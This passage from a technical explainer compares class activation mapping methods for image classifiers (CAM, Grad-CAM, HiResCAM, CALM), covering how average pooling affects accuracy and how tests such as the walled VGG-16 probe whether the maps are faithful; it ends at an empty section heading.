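If a network already averages its feature maps but has the wrong classes, one can freeze its convolutional layers and train only a new linear classifier on the pooled values. This takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. CAM then uses the new classifier's weights as it would use those of the original head.

Zhou and colleagues used this procedure for their bird maps. They also trained linear classifiers (support vector machines) on GoogLeNet-GAP's pooled features for eight sets of photographs of scenes, objects and actions. Their accuracy was close to that of classifiers trained on the original GoogLeNet's pooled features, for example 51.3 against 51.7 percent on SUN397, a set of scenes. The maps often marked sensible regions, such as the mop for "cleaning the floor" and the pan and bowl for "cooking".

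The new classes don't have to be objects. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to separate 350 street photographs containing text from randomly chosen outdoor scenes. CAM highlighted the text, although nobody had marked where it was. They presented only example maps and used no separate test images, so the experiment shows that the procedure can work but not how reliably.

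Adding classes this way takes less computation than fine-tuning because it involves running the network only once on each training image and storing the results. Each new class then requires training only 1,024 weights and a bias, whereas fine-tuning runs the images through the network repeatedly and adjusts millions of weights.

CAM requires training a new linear model only for classes the network doesn't already have, although the procedure above may be why people often say it always requires one for each class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has a head with 2,048 weights for each of the 1,000 classes, and CAM can use all of them immediately.

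In principle, the same shortcut could turn VGG into a GAP-linear network. An engineer could average the last feature maps, freeze the convolutional layers and train only a linear head. But VGG's channels were trained to feed large fully connected layers, so their averages may separate the classes less well than those of a network trained with average pooling.

### Frozen encoders in 2026

Today the frozen network is often an encoder, a large network trained to produce general-purpose features and not to recognize a fixed list of classes. Karjauv tested ten of these on MS-COCO, whose photographs show 80 kinds of object. About 60 percent of the training images contained more than one kind, but Karjauv gave each image a single label, chosen at random from the objects present. Only a linear head learned from these labels. Karjauv then applied it to every cell and compared the results with outlines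 of the objects:

| Encoder | Pooling during pre-training | Images with the right class in at least one object cell | Object cells with the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Attention | 50.7% | 44.8% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | Average | 89.4% | 59.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Class token | 74.5% | 61.8% |
| DINOv1 ResNet-50 | Average | 87.1% | 59.0% |
| DINOv1 ViT-B/16 | Class token | 51.6% | 16.1% |
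| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Class token | 93.5% | 69.0% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | Class token | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | Average | 90.3% | 66.3% |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | Class token | 78.4% | 54.7% |
| BEiT-3 ViT-B/16 | Class token | 80.5% | 60.6% |

The three encoders pre-trained with average pooling had detection rates between 87 and 91 percent. Encoders with a class token ranged from 51.6 to 93.5 percent, so their maps can be useful but are less predictable. With the DINOv1 transformer, the right class was the top class in only 16.1 percent of object cells, although it appeared somewhere in the background in 90.5 percent of images, so a map from this encoder could easily send a viewer to the wrong part of the picture.

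Detection is as lenient a measure here as it was on ImageNet, and it also favors the transformers because their grids are finer. DINOv2 has 256 cells, so it has more chances to be right than a network with 49. It also placed the right class in the background in 93.2 percent of images, and in 77.1 percent even after Karjauv covered the object, probably because the linear head had learned which surroundings tend to accompany each object.

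Karjauv also scaled the features to a standard length before the linear head. If this scaling came after pooling, the cell scores don't average exactly to the image's score, for the same reason as with layer normalization. Training the linear head on plain averages of a frozen encoder's patch tokens, without scaling the averages, gives exact maps.

### Tasks other than classification

CAM can explain any number that a network computes as a linear function of its pooled features. Zhou and colleagues noted that this includes regression, in which a network predicts a quantity instead of a class. If a GAP-linear network estimated a person's age from a photograph, the map would show how many years each cell added to or subtracted from the estimate. The bias could matter more here than in classification. If it were 40 years, for example, the map would explain only how the estimate differs from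 40.

Selvaraju and colleagues argued that networks of this kind may not work for tasks such as captioning images or answering questions about them. But Zhou and colleagues had already applied CAM to a simple question-answering model, which had an overall accuracy of 55.89 percent on a standard test. In their examples, CAM highlighted image regions relevant to the predicted answers.

This works if the model treats each possible answer as a class and adds up separate contributions from the picture and the question:

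$$S_a = \sum_k w_k^a F_k + \sum_j v_j^a q_j + b_a$$

Here the values $q_j$ represent the words of the question. CAM can divide the first sum among the grid cells, but the map leaves out the second sum because it has no location in the picture. If a model answers "yellow" to every question about a banana's colour without using the picture, nearly all the score comes from the question. After normalization, the heatmap might still show a bright spot on the banana.

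The objection is stronger for models that combine the image and the question nonlinearly, because each channel's weight then depends on the question. It also applies to captioning models that pass image features through a recurrent network, which generates one word at a time and uses nonlinear steps throughout. Grad-CAM can still produce a map for each word because it needs only gradients.

In some fields, researchers choose the output layers with CAM in mind. In *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) analysed microscope slides of tissue, which are so large that software first cuts them into thousands of tiles. A frozen network turns each tile into a list of features, and a second network combines the tiles to classify the whole slide. Chen and colleagues built a convolutional and a transformer version of this second network, both ending in average pooling and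 a linear classifier. They called CAM the "primary reason" for using average pooling, though they also mentioned that this pooling was easy to implement in both versions.

The map has one value per tile instead of one per grid cell. Slides in CAMELYON16, a dataset for detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, have about 11,500 tiles on average, so the map is far more detailed than a 7 by 7 grid. It can't show which part of a tile mattered, though. In the examples that Chen and colleagues published, the convolutional version marked the cancerous regions better than the transformer. Both versions classified slides more accurately than the competing methods in most of their tests. Chen and colleagues planned for CAM from the start, so they didn't have to alter an existing classifier, and the maps explain the same network that makes the predictions.

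## Does fitting a network for CAM make it less accurate?

Using CAM does not reduce the accuracy of a network such as ResNet-50, which already has the design CAM needs. Accuracy might fall in networks whose final layers have to be replaced. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in 2015 by comparing three well-known classifiers with their altered versions on ImageNet's validation photographs. Top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the network's highest-scoring class was wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the right class was not among its five highest.

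| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, altered | Top-5 error, original | Top-5 error, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 31.2% | 33.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| AlexNet, two layers added | 42.6% | 44.9% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

Zhou and colleagues described the loss as "1-2%" in most cases. This fits the top-5 errors, which rose by 0.8 points for VGG, 1.9 for GoogLeNet and 1.4 for AlexNet with the added layers. Top-1 error, which matters more to someone who sees only one answer, rose by 2.2, 3.1 and 2.3 points for the same networks, and by 8.5 points for AlexNet without the added layers.

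Selvaraju and colleagues used this loss to argue for Grad-CAM. They wrote that CAM trades performance for transparency, while Grad-CAM explains an existing network without changing it. For VGG-16, they listed a top-1 error of 30.38 percent for the original network and 33.40 percent for the altered one. The loss looks larger than in the table above because their error for the original network is 0.8 points lower.

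Fitting VGG for CAM made it less accurate. But Zhou and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from average pooling.

### Pooling, depth and resolution

GoogLeNet already ended in average pooling and a linear head, so neither can explain the extra errors it made after it was fitted for CAM. Those errors must come from replacing its last layers to enlarge the grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 cells, or from the retraining that followed.

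The altered GoogLeNet classified less accurately than the original but located objects better. Its top-1 localization error was 56.40 percent, compared with 60.09 percent for the original, even though this test also counts a wrong class as an error. Among the photographs each network classified correctly, the original drew an accurate enough box for 59 percent and the altered one for 67 percent.

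The AlexNet results suggest that the number of layers matters more than whether they are fully connected. Adding two convolutional layers before the pooling recovered 6.2 of the 8.5 points lost, without restoring any of the large fully connected layers. Network in Network, which was designed with average pooling, had a top-1 error of 41.9 percent in the same comparison, slightly lower than the original AlexNet's.

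Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, tested the effect of pooling by changing only what followed the convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, the test error was 11.59 percent with a fully connected layer and 10.41 percent with average pooling. Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training to reduce overfitting, lowered the fully connected version's error to 10.88 percent.

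Averaging is a linear function, so a fully connected layer could have learned the same averages. The layer's extra flexibility made the network less accurate on new images.

In one comparison, which used an older, simpler kind of convolutional network, average pooling had a higher error (16.46 percent) than a fully connected layer with dropout (15.99 percent). Lin and colleagues suggested that simple convolutional layers may be too weak to work well with average pooling. Their networks had no linear head, so each of the last channels had to detect a whole class by itself. In CAM's usual design, each channel has less to do because the head can combine many channels.

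In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) found that replacing fully connected layers with average pooling raised GoogLeNet's top-1 accuracy by about 0.6 percent.

### A finer grid without removing layers

The finer grid doesn't have to reduce accuracy either. *Dilated Residual Networks* (Yu, Koltun and Funkhouser, 2017) enlarged the final grid of several ResNets from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28 cells without removing layers or adding weights.

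They did this by stopping the last two reductions in grid size. On its own, that change would shrink the area of the picture that each later kernel covers. They compensated with dilation, which spaces a kernel's weights apart. A 3 by 3 kernel with a dilation of 2 reads every second cell, so its nine weights span an area of 5 by 5 cells. Trained from scratch on ImageNet, the dilated networks had lower top-1 errors than the originals:

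| Network | 7 by 7 grid | 28 by 28 grid |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.43% | 28.00% |
| ResNet-34 | 27.73% | 24.81% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.01% | 22.94% |

Localization improved as well, so there is no inherent trade-off between resolution and accuracy. GoogLeNet probably lost accuracy because it lost layers. Yu and colleagues argued that a coarse grid can erase thin or small objects, such as a tripod, before the network can recognize them.

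The drawback of the finer grid is extra computation. The last group of layers has to produce outputs at 784 positions rather than 49, so those layers need 16 times as much arithmetic and memory.

Dilation also produced false patterns in the maps. A kernel that skips cells can turn one bright cell into a lattice of bright cells, which a viewer might mistake for detail in the photograph. Yu and colleagues removed most of these patterns by redesigning some early layers and adding layers with less dilation at the end. For the network based on ResNet-18, these changes lowered the error further, to 24.86 percent, but increased the number of weights from 11.7 million to 21.1 million.

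Someone who already has an ordinary ResNet would still need to train a new network to get the finer map.

### Average pooling in current networks

GAP-linear networks in 2026 are far more accurate than the networks Zhou and colleagues altered. In Karjauv's tests, Swin-B, for which CAM is exact, classified 83.1 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. The original VGG, with all its fully connected layers, classified 68.8 percent correctly.

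Better training has also changed accuracy more than the 2015 alterations did. ResNet-50 classified 76.0 percent of the photographs correctly in Yu and colleagues' experiments and 80.3 percent in Karjauv's. The architecture is the same, so newer training methods probably account for the 4.3-point gain. VGG lost about half that much accuracy when Zhou and colleagues fitted it for CAM.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that average pooling doesn't reduce accuracy, since the same networks might do better with a different ending. Three sets of experiments tested this by changing the ending and little else. Karjauv trained two networks with average pooling and either a linear head or a three-layer head. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compared average pooling with class attention, in which a class token near the end of the network gathers information from the patches. *LBMamba* (2025) compared average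 pooling with class tokens in LBVim-Ti, a network that processes the patches as a sequence.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy with average pooling and the simpler head | Accuracy with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.5% | 71.4% (three-layer head) |
| ViT-S/32, ImageNet | 70.3% | 70.1% (three-layer head) |
| XCiT-Nano, ImageNet | 70.35% | 70.48% (class attention) |
| XCiT-Small, ImageNet | 80.70% | 81.81% (class attention) |
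| LBVim-Ti, 100 ImageNet classes | 82.24% | 81.04% (class token in the middle) |

The largest accuracy loss from average pooling is 1.1 points, and the largest gain is 1.2 points. The largest gain would be 3.2 points if LBVim-Ti's class token were at the start of the sequence, as is usual in vision transformers.

Broader comparisons are also mixed. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) found that class tokens generally gave the best classification results on large or fine-grained image sets. In a model based on Swin, which has no class token, plain averaging was the best of the fixed pooling methods. Attention pooling often did worse than simpler methods unless labelled data was plentiful. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) tested three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, with an added mask that accounts for the distance between patches. With this mask, average pooling often did slightly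 better than a class token.

Accuracy is therefore little reason to avoid average pooling when designing a new network. The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty in ImageNet's labels. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 80.3 to 86.1 percent when Karjauv used a revised set of labels, which can list several objects per photograph, and counted an answer as correct if it matched any of them.

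Accuracy can also suffer when someone chooses the training settings that give the best maps. Choe and colleagues chose settings this way in their localization experiments, and their CAM version of VGG classified only 50.1 percent of bird photographs correctly. A VGG trained with Hide-and-Seek reached 75.9 percent, but its maps located the birds less well. Classification and localization performance generally didn't correlate across their experiments, so anyone who selects a network by its maps should check its accuracy separately.

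### Why averaging can miss small objects

Averaging does have a predictable weakness with small objects. Suppose a photograph shows a small hen in front of a wall of hay. The hen covers two cells of a 7 by 7 grid, and "hen" scores 20 in each of them and 0 in the other 47. Its average is 40/49, or about 0.8. If "hay" scores 1 in every cell, its average is 1 and the network classifies the photograph as "hay", even though "hen" scores 20 times as high as "hay" in the cells the hen covers.

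This kind of dilution could explain the gap in Karjauv's ImageNet-A results. ResNet-50 classified only 7.2 percent of the images correctly but had the right class in at least one cell for 38.9 percent. For MaxViT-B, the figures were 23.3 and 56.9 percent. Karjauv concluded that many of the errors arise when the network combines its local evidence.

The 38.9 percent is not an accuracy, because it gives the network 49 answers per image and requires only one to be right. Somebody has to know the right class already to pick out the correct cell. If every cell had just a 1 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, at least one would be right in

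$$1 - 0.99^{49} \approx 39\%$$

of images. Real cells are not independent, since neighbouring cells see much of the same picture, but the calculation shows how little reliability such a figure requires.

A better test would be to train the network with another pooling rule and score its single answer. Zhou and colleagues did this with global max pooling, which can't dilute a strong response. GoogLeNet's top-1 error on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 35.6 percent with max pooling and 35.0 percent with average pooling, so avoiding dilution brought no overall benefit on these photographs. The result might differ for photographs in which the objects are usually small.

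CAM can at least reveal the problem. In the example, the map for "hen" would have two bright cells, and comparing it with the map for "hay" on the same scale would show that "hen" scored lower only because the hen was small.

### Designs that restrict the network further

Some researchers have changed the classifier more than CAM requires, in order to get maps with a clearer meaning. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* objects that CAM's values are hard to put into words and don't add up to the predicted probability. Its alternative, CALM, treats the location of the decisive evidence as an unknown quantity $z$ that the network has to estimate:

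$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

One branch of the network gives the class probabilities at each cell, $p(y \mid x,z)$. The other gives the probability that the decisive evidence is in that cell, $p(z \mid x)$. The map for class $y$ shows their product, so each value is the probability that the evidence is in that cell and the class is $y$. The values add up to the predicted probability of $y$.

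In the cat and dog example, applying softmax to each cell gave "cat" probabilities of about 100, 50, 1 and 1 percent. If the second branch gave the cells probabilities of 50, 10, 20 and 20 percent, the map's top row would contain about 50 and 5 percent, and each bottom cell well under 1 percent. The network's probability for "cat" would be the sum of all four cells, about 55 percent.

This clarity makes classification harder, because CALM converts each cell's scores to probabilities before combining the cells. Suppose one cell shows a dog's head, which fits breeds A and C, and another shows its body, which fits breeds A and B. Each cell gives a score of 5 to the breeds that fit and 0 to the other. An ordinary GAP-linear network averages the scores to 5 for A and 2.5 for each of the others, and softmax then gives A a probability of 86 percent. CALM applies softmax to each cell first, so each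 cell splits its probability almost equally between two breeds. If both cells have equal weight, A ends up with only about 50 percent.

The paper tested two ways of training CALM on a ResNet-50. One directly maximizes the probability of the right class. The other, expectation-maximization, also uses the network's current estimate of where the evidence lies as a training target. Their classification accuracies were:

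| Network | Birds | OpenImages | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 70.6% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| CALM, expectation-maximization | 71.8% | 70.1% | 70.4% |
| CALM, direct training | 59.6% | 70.9% | 70.6% |

On ImageNet, CALM lost about 4 points of accuracy whether it was trained by expectation-maximization or directly, more than VGG or GoogLeNet lost in 2015. Expectation-maximization produced better maps than CAM in a test on pairs of bird species that differ in up to three body parts. The difference between the two species' maps found those parts with an average precision of 34.3 percent, compared with 29.6 percent for CAM. Direct training scored lower than CAM, at 27.3 percent, and also reduced classification accuracy on birds by 11 points.

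In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (March 2026) restricted the network in another way and lost less accuracy. They removed the linear head and assigned each class its own fixed group of channels. The class score is the average of all the activations in that group, and the class's map is the average of the group's feature maps. They proved that this map is identical to the one Grad-CAM would produce.

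They also wanted each channel to keep its meaning throughout the network, so they limited how much one layer can change the output of the last:

$$X_L = \max\!\Big(0,\ \big(1-\tfrac{1}{L}\big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh\big(F(X_{L-1})\big)\Big)$$

Here $X_L$ is the output of layer $L$ and $F$ stands for the layer's convolutions. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the new contribution at layer 20 can't exceed 0.05. A user can therefore follow a class's maps from layer to layer and see roughly where in the network the evidence appears.

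The network computes its outputs by dividing each score by the total instead of using softmax. Adding the same amount to every score would therefore change the outputs, whereas with softmax it could change the maps without changing the outputs. However, the activations are never negative, so a map can't show evidence against a class.

Farvardin and Chapman trained their network with a deliberately simple procedure and compared it with ResNets trained in both the simple and the standard way:

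| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned network, pooling only | 93.13% | 77.03% | 81.78% |
| Aligned network, linear head | 93.80% | 75.32% | 77.50% |
| Same layers without either restriction | 92.97% | 75.07% | 76.98% |
| ResNet-18, simple training | 93.57% | 73.96% | 77.74% |
| Best ResNet, standard training | 94.89% | 78.10% | 83.44% |

The restricted network was more accurate than its unrestricted counterpart on all three datasets, by 4.8 points on the ImageNet classes. It was 1.1 to 1.8 points less accurate than the best ResNet with standard training. That gap could narrow or widen if the restricted network had the same training, which raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.7 points on the ImageNet classes.

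The design may also be hard to scale up. The network used 600 channels for 100 classes, so all 1,000 ImageNet classes would need about 6,000 channels at the same ratio.

### Must interpretability cost accuracy?

Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "typically exists". Their example was rule-based expert systems, which are easy to follow but not very accurate. Deep networks gained accuracy by replacing understandable steps with many layers trained together. The CALM paper calls the trade-off "unavoidable".

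Cynthia Rudin, by contrast, argued in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019) that making a model interpretable does not necessarily make it less accurate. She argued that developers who understand a model can find its faults and improve it, which may make it more accurate. The paper urges developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Restricting a network to suit CAM doesn't always make it less accurate. A restriction can't improve the best possible fit to the training images, because it only removes functions the network could compute. But accuracy also depends on how well the network handles new images and on which function training finds. Lin and colleagues' fully connected layer could have computed average pooling, yet it made more errors than average pooling did, and Farvardin and Chapman's network improved when they restricted it. Even CALM,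 trained with expectation-maximization, was 1.2 points more accurate than the ordinary classifier on birds.

These results support Rudin's claim that the trade-off is avoidable, though CALM's lower accuracy on ImageNet shows that a particular restriction can still reduce accuracy substantially. CAM's restriction is among those that reduce it less, since it only requires the network to add up evidence from different parts of the image.

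## What is lost by using Grad-CAM to avoid retraining?

Grad-CAM doesn't change the network or its accuracy, so its maps concern the original network's decisions rather than those of a retrained substitute. But it gives up CAM's exact breakdown of the class score. Nothing is lost on GAP-linear networks, where the two methods agree except on negative values, but the loss can be serious on networks that weight the same channel differently across the image.

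### The case for leaving the network alone

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM on the original VGG-16 with CAM on the altered version, using ImageNet's localization test. They drew Grad-CAM's boxes around regions where the heatmap exceeded 15 percent of its maximum, while Zhou and colleagues had used 20 percent for CAM.

| Method and network | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error | Top-1 classification error | Top-5 classification error |
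|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, original VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% | 10.89% |
| CAM, altered VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% | 12.20% |

Grad-CAM did slightly better than CAM with one guess and slightly worse with five. The test counts a wrong class as an error, so Grad-CAM benefits from the original network's better classification. Among the photographs that each network classified correctly, CAM's boxes were a little better, with 64.3 percent good enough compared with 62.5 percent for Grad-CAM. But retraining didn't help someone who wanted both the right class and a good box from a single guess.

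Grad-CAM also works on models that combine image features in ways CAM can't handle. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a captioning model by taking the gradient of the caption's log probability. For one photograph, the map highlighted a pizza and a man but not the woman nearby, whom the caption didn't mention. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" marked the lower part and the map for "yellow" marked the cap. Selvaraju and colleagues chose these examples, but over 1,374 question-image pairs, the maps had a rank correlation of only 0.136 with where people had looked to find the answer.

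Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM maps suggested that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. The training pictures came from an image search in which 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, test accuracy rose from 82 to 90 percent. The maps didn't have to be exact to be useful here, because the researchers could check the suspected fault by counting the men and women in the pictures.

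Selvaraju and colleagues also argued that Grad-CAM was more faithful than CAM. They covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how the score changed, and compared these changes with each method's maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Both values are low, and the comparison is hard to interpret because CAM's maps explain the altered network, while the scores may have come from the original VGG.

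### What averaging the gradients removes

Suppose a network feeds its last feature maps into one fully connected layer without pooling, so every cell of every channel has its own weight. For a single channel with two cells, whose activations are 4 and 1 and whose weights are +1 and −1, the score is 4 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 3.

The gradient at each cell equals its weight, so the gradients are +1 and −1 and average to zero. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by this average and produces a blank map, even though the left cell added 4 to the score and the right cell subtracted 1.

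Averaging can also highlight a cell that had no effect. Let the weights be 1 and 0 and the activations 2 and 6. The whole score of 2 comes from the left cell. The average weight is 0.5, so Grad-CAM assigns 1 to the left cell and 3 to the right one:

| Weights | Activations | Score | Contribution of each cell | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 4, 1 | 3 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2, 6 | 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

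As Draelos and Carin point out, Grad-CAM can only multiply each feature map by one number. It can strengthen, weaken or invert the whole pattern, but it can't keep one part and discard another. A real network has hundreds of channels, so an entirely blank map is unlikely, but the errors in different channels won't necessarily cancel out.

Average pooling prevents this problem at the last layer because it gives every cell of a channel the same weight. The problem returns if someone applies Grad-CAM to an earlier layer, where the gradients usually vary from cell to cell.

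### HiResCAM and its guarantee

HiResCAM leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\, f_k(x,y)$$

Draelos and Carin proved that this map is exact for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. Let $w_k^c(x,y)$ be the weight that connects channel $k$ at cell $(x,y)$ to class $c$. The class score is

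$$S_c = \sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y) + b_c$$

Each activation appears once in this sum, multiplied by its weight, so its gradient is $w_k^c(x,y)$. Substituting this into the formula for HiResCAM gives

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y), \qquad \sum_{x,y} H_c(x,y) = S_c - b_c$$

The values on the map are therefore the terms the network adds up to get the score. HiResCAM gives 4 and −1 in the first small example, and 2 and 0 in the second. It uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM, so it is more accurate without needing an extra backward pass.

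With several fully connected layers and nonlinear steps between them, neither method has this guarantee. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing an activation altogether. Suppose two cells have activations $a$ and $b$, and the last two layers compute

$$S = 5 - \max(0,\ 5 - a - b)$$

If both activations are 5, the score is 5. Slightly changing either one doesn't affect the score, so both gradients are zero. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce blank maps, even though removing both activations would lower the score to zero.

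Part of the guarantee still holds, however many layers follow. HiResCAM never highlights a cell with no connection to the score, because that cell's gradient is always zero. But a cell it leaves blank may still have affected the score.

For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a GAP-linear network or HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer. The original VGG has three fully connected layers, so HiResCAM doesn't fully replace retraining where people most want to avoid it. In 2026, Eshghi and colleagues list as an open problem that no way of choosing weights yet combines guaranteed causal faithfulness with high resolution, low computational demands and use on any model.

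Grad-CAM's averaging is likely to do harm in face recognition, because software usually aligns the faces first. The eyes then fall in roughly the same cells each time, so a network has good reason to weight a channel differently there. *FAME* tested three face recognition networks that flatten their feature maps instead of pooling them. An element-wise version of Grad-CAM, which skips the averaging, beat ordinary Grad-CAM in all 24 combinations of network and test.

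The test measured how often the network correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person as the pixels brightest in the heatmap were removed or restored. On people wearing glasses, with the largest network, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) fell from 72.62 to 60.44, and the area under the insertion curve (higher is better) rose from 77.89 to 90.09. In the same paper's tests on ImageNet classifiers, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM scored almost identically, as expected for networks with average pooling.

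### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on everyday photographs

Draelos and Carin needed networks on which the two methods differ, so they removed the average pooling from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, added a convolutional layer and a fully connected layer, and trained the modified networks on Pascal VOC 2012. They then compared the two methods' maps on 1,449 validation images.

They first measured the distance between each map and the terms the network had added up. For HiResCAM this distance is zero by definition, so the experiment doesn't independently confirm the proof. For Grad-CAM the average distance was above zero for every class on both networks, and on the ResNet it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. These distances have no natural scale, so they show that Grad-CAM's maps differed from the network's calculation but not how badly they would mislead a viewer.

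HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM at outlining objects. Draelos and Carin chose the best cut-off for each method, class and network, then measured the IoU between the maps and the true outlines. On the ResNet, the mean IoU was 31.8 percent for Grad-CAM and 29.1 percent for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, the gap was only half a point (29.4 against 28.9), and HiResCAM scored higher for nine of the 20 classes, including birds and aeroplanes.

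Draelos and Carin suspected that Grad-CAM spreads the highlight beyond the regions the network used. They showed 42 online workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, without saying which method had produced each map. Five workers answered each question. For dogs, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger in 71 percent of answers and HiResCAM's in 14 percent. There were exceptions, such as potted plants, for which HiResCAM's highlight was usually bigger. The workers also found Grad-CAM's highlight more focused on the named object for 18 of the 20 classes.

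A large, smooth highlight on a dog looks like a better explanation than a small, ragged one, even if the network used only the small region. People who choose an explanation method by looking at its maps may therefore choose the less accurate one.

The error can matter more in medicine. In two chest scans, Grad-CAM maps suggested that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and body wall. HiResCAM maps of the same predictions marked the lungs. Two selected scans aren't enough to tell how often this happens, but a doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a network that was using the right part of the scan.

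### Why overlap with the object doesn't measure faithfulness

Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. For the network that recognized horses from copyright watermarks, a faithful map could have an IoU of zero with the horse, and a map that marked exactly the horse would be wrong despite an IoU of 100 percent. Judging correctness by IoU assumes that the network used the object, which is often what the user wants to find out.

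Their own results support the argument. HiResCAM had the lower overall IoU on both of their networks, even though it reproduces the calculation exactly. Likewise, Grad-CAM's good localization on VGG-16 shows that its boxes are useful without showing that its maps are faithful.

They go too far, though, in saying that only a proof can show whether a method is faithful to a type of model. Researchers can also build a network in which they know certain regions have no effect, and check whether a method highlights them. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, did this by joining four photographs into a 2 by 2 grid. They processed each photograph separately and gave each its own classification head, so only the top left photograph could affect the score under study. The bottom right photograph showed the same class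 but had no connection to that score.

Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs. It weights each channel by its average gradient, which shows which channels mattered but not where, and the disconnected photograph activated the same channels. Multiplying gradients by activations cell by cell, as HiResCAM does, put almost all the highlight on the connected photograph. The result held on both VGG-19 and ResNet-152. It doesn't count against CAM on an ordinary ResNet, where the pooling includes every cell, because Rao and colleagues had removed that pooling to isolate the photographs.

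Such a test can expose false highlights, but it can't confirm that a map gives the right values within the connected region, so a proof is still better for that purpose.

Draelos and Carin do see one use for IoU. If a method is known to be faithful, a low IoU is evidence about the network rather than the method. They took the low values on Pascal VOC as a sign that their networks made some use of the background. This is possible, but a network that recognized dogs entirely by their heads would also score low. If the head covered a fifth of the dog, a perfect map of it would have an IoU of 20 percent with no bright cells in the background. The share of positive evidence that falls outside the object would measure reliance on the background more directly.

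### A network that can't use the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the same weakness on a network that processes a whole picture at once. They used ImageNet to train a version of VGG-16 with a 14 by 14 grid and three fully connected layers. In the first fully connected layer, they permanently set all the weights for the grid's bottom nine rows to zero, so the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, or 24 percent of its area, had no influence on the prediction.

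The restriction lowered top-1 accuracy from 71.5 to 66.5 percent, so the network still worked reasonably well. The researchers tested it on 100 pictures made by pasting together two photographs of the same kind of animal, one above the other, and on 100 generated pictures of one animal on top of another. In each picture, the lower animal was mostly in the area the network couldn't use.

They measured how much of each map lay in that area by squaring the map's values, adding them up, and taking the square root. They then divided the result by the same quantity for the whole map. A perfectly even map would score about 49 percent. The averages for the main methods were:

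| Method | Pasted photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM's maps favoured the part of the picture that counted, but they often highlighted the lower animal too. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did hardly any better, despite running the network many times, because they also give each channel a single weight for the whole grid. Of the eight methods tested, only HiResCAM left the lower animal's area blank. This is the part of its guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of layers.

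HiResCAM made a different mistake. It left the bottom 61 percent of the picture blank because nine of the 14 rows of cells had no connection to the score. It was right about those cells, but only 24 percent of the picture had no influence. The rest of the blank area could still affect the prediction through the receptive fields of cells higher up.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a related result for a simple untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. If the lower half of the linear layer's weights are zero and the others are random, Grad-CAM's map is positive on average even in the unused half, wherever the picture contains something that activates the channels. The proof requires more than 20 channels. Grad-CAM discards negative values, which contributes to this result because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often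 and only the positive ones remain. The VGG experiment is stronger evidence because the theorem doesn't cover trained networks.

Few real networks are built with such a wall, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary Grad-CAM maps mislead. But it does show that a cell can be bright without contributing to the score. This error can't occur on a GAP-linear network, because no cell has its own weight that could be zero.

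### What the randomization tests show

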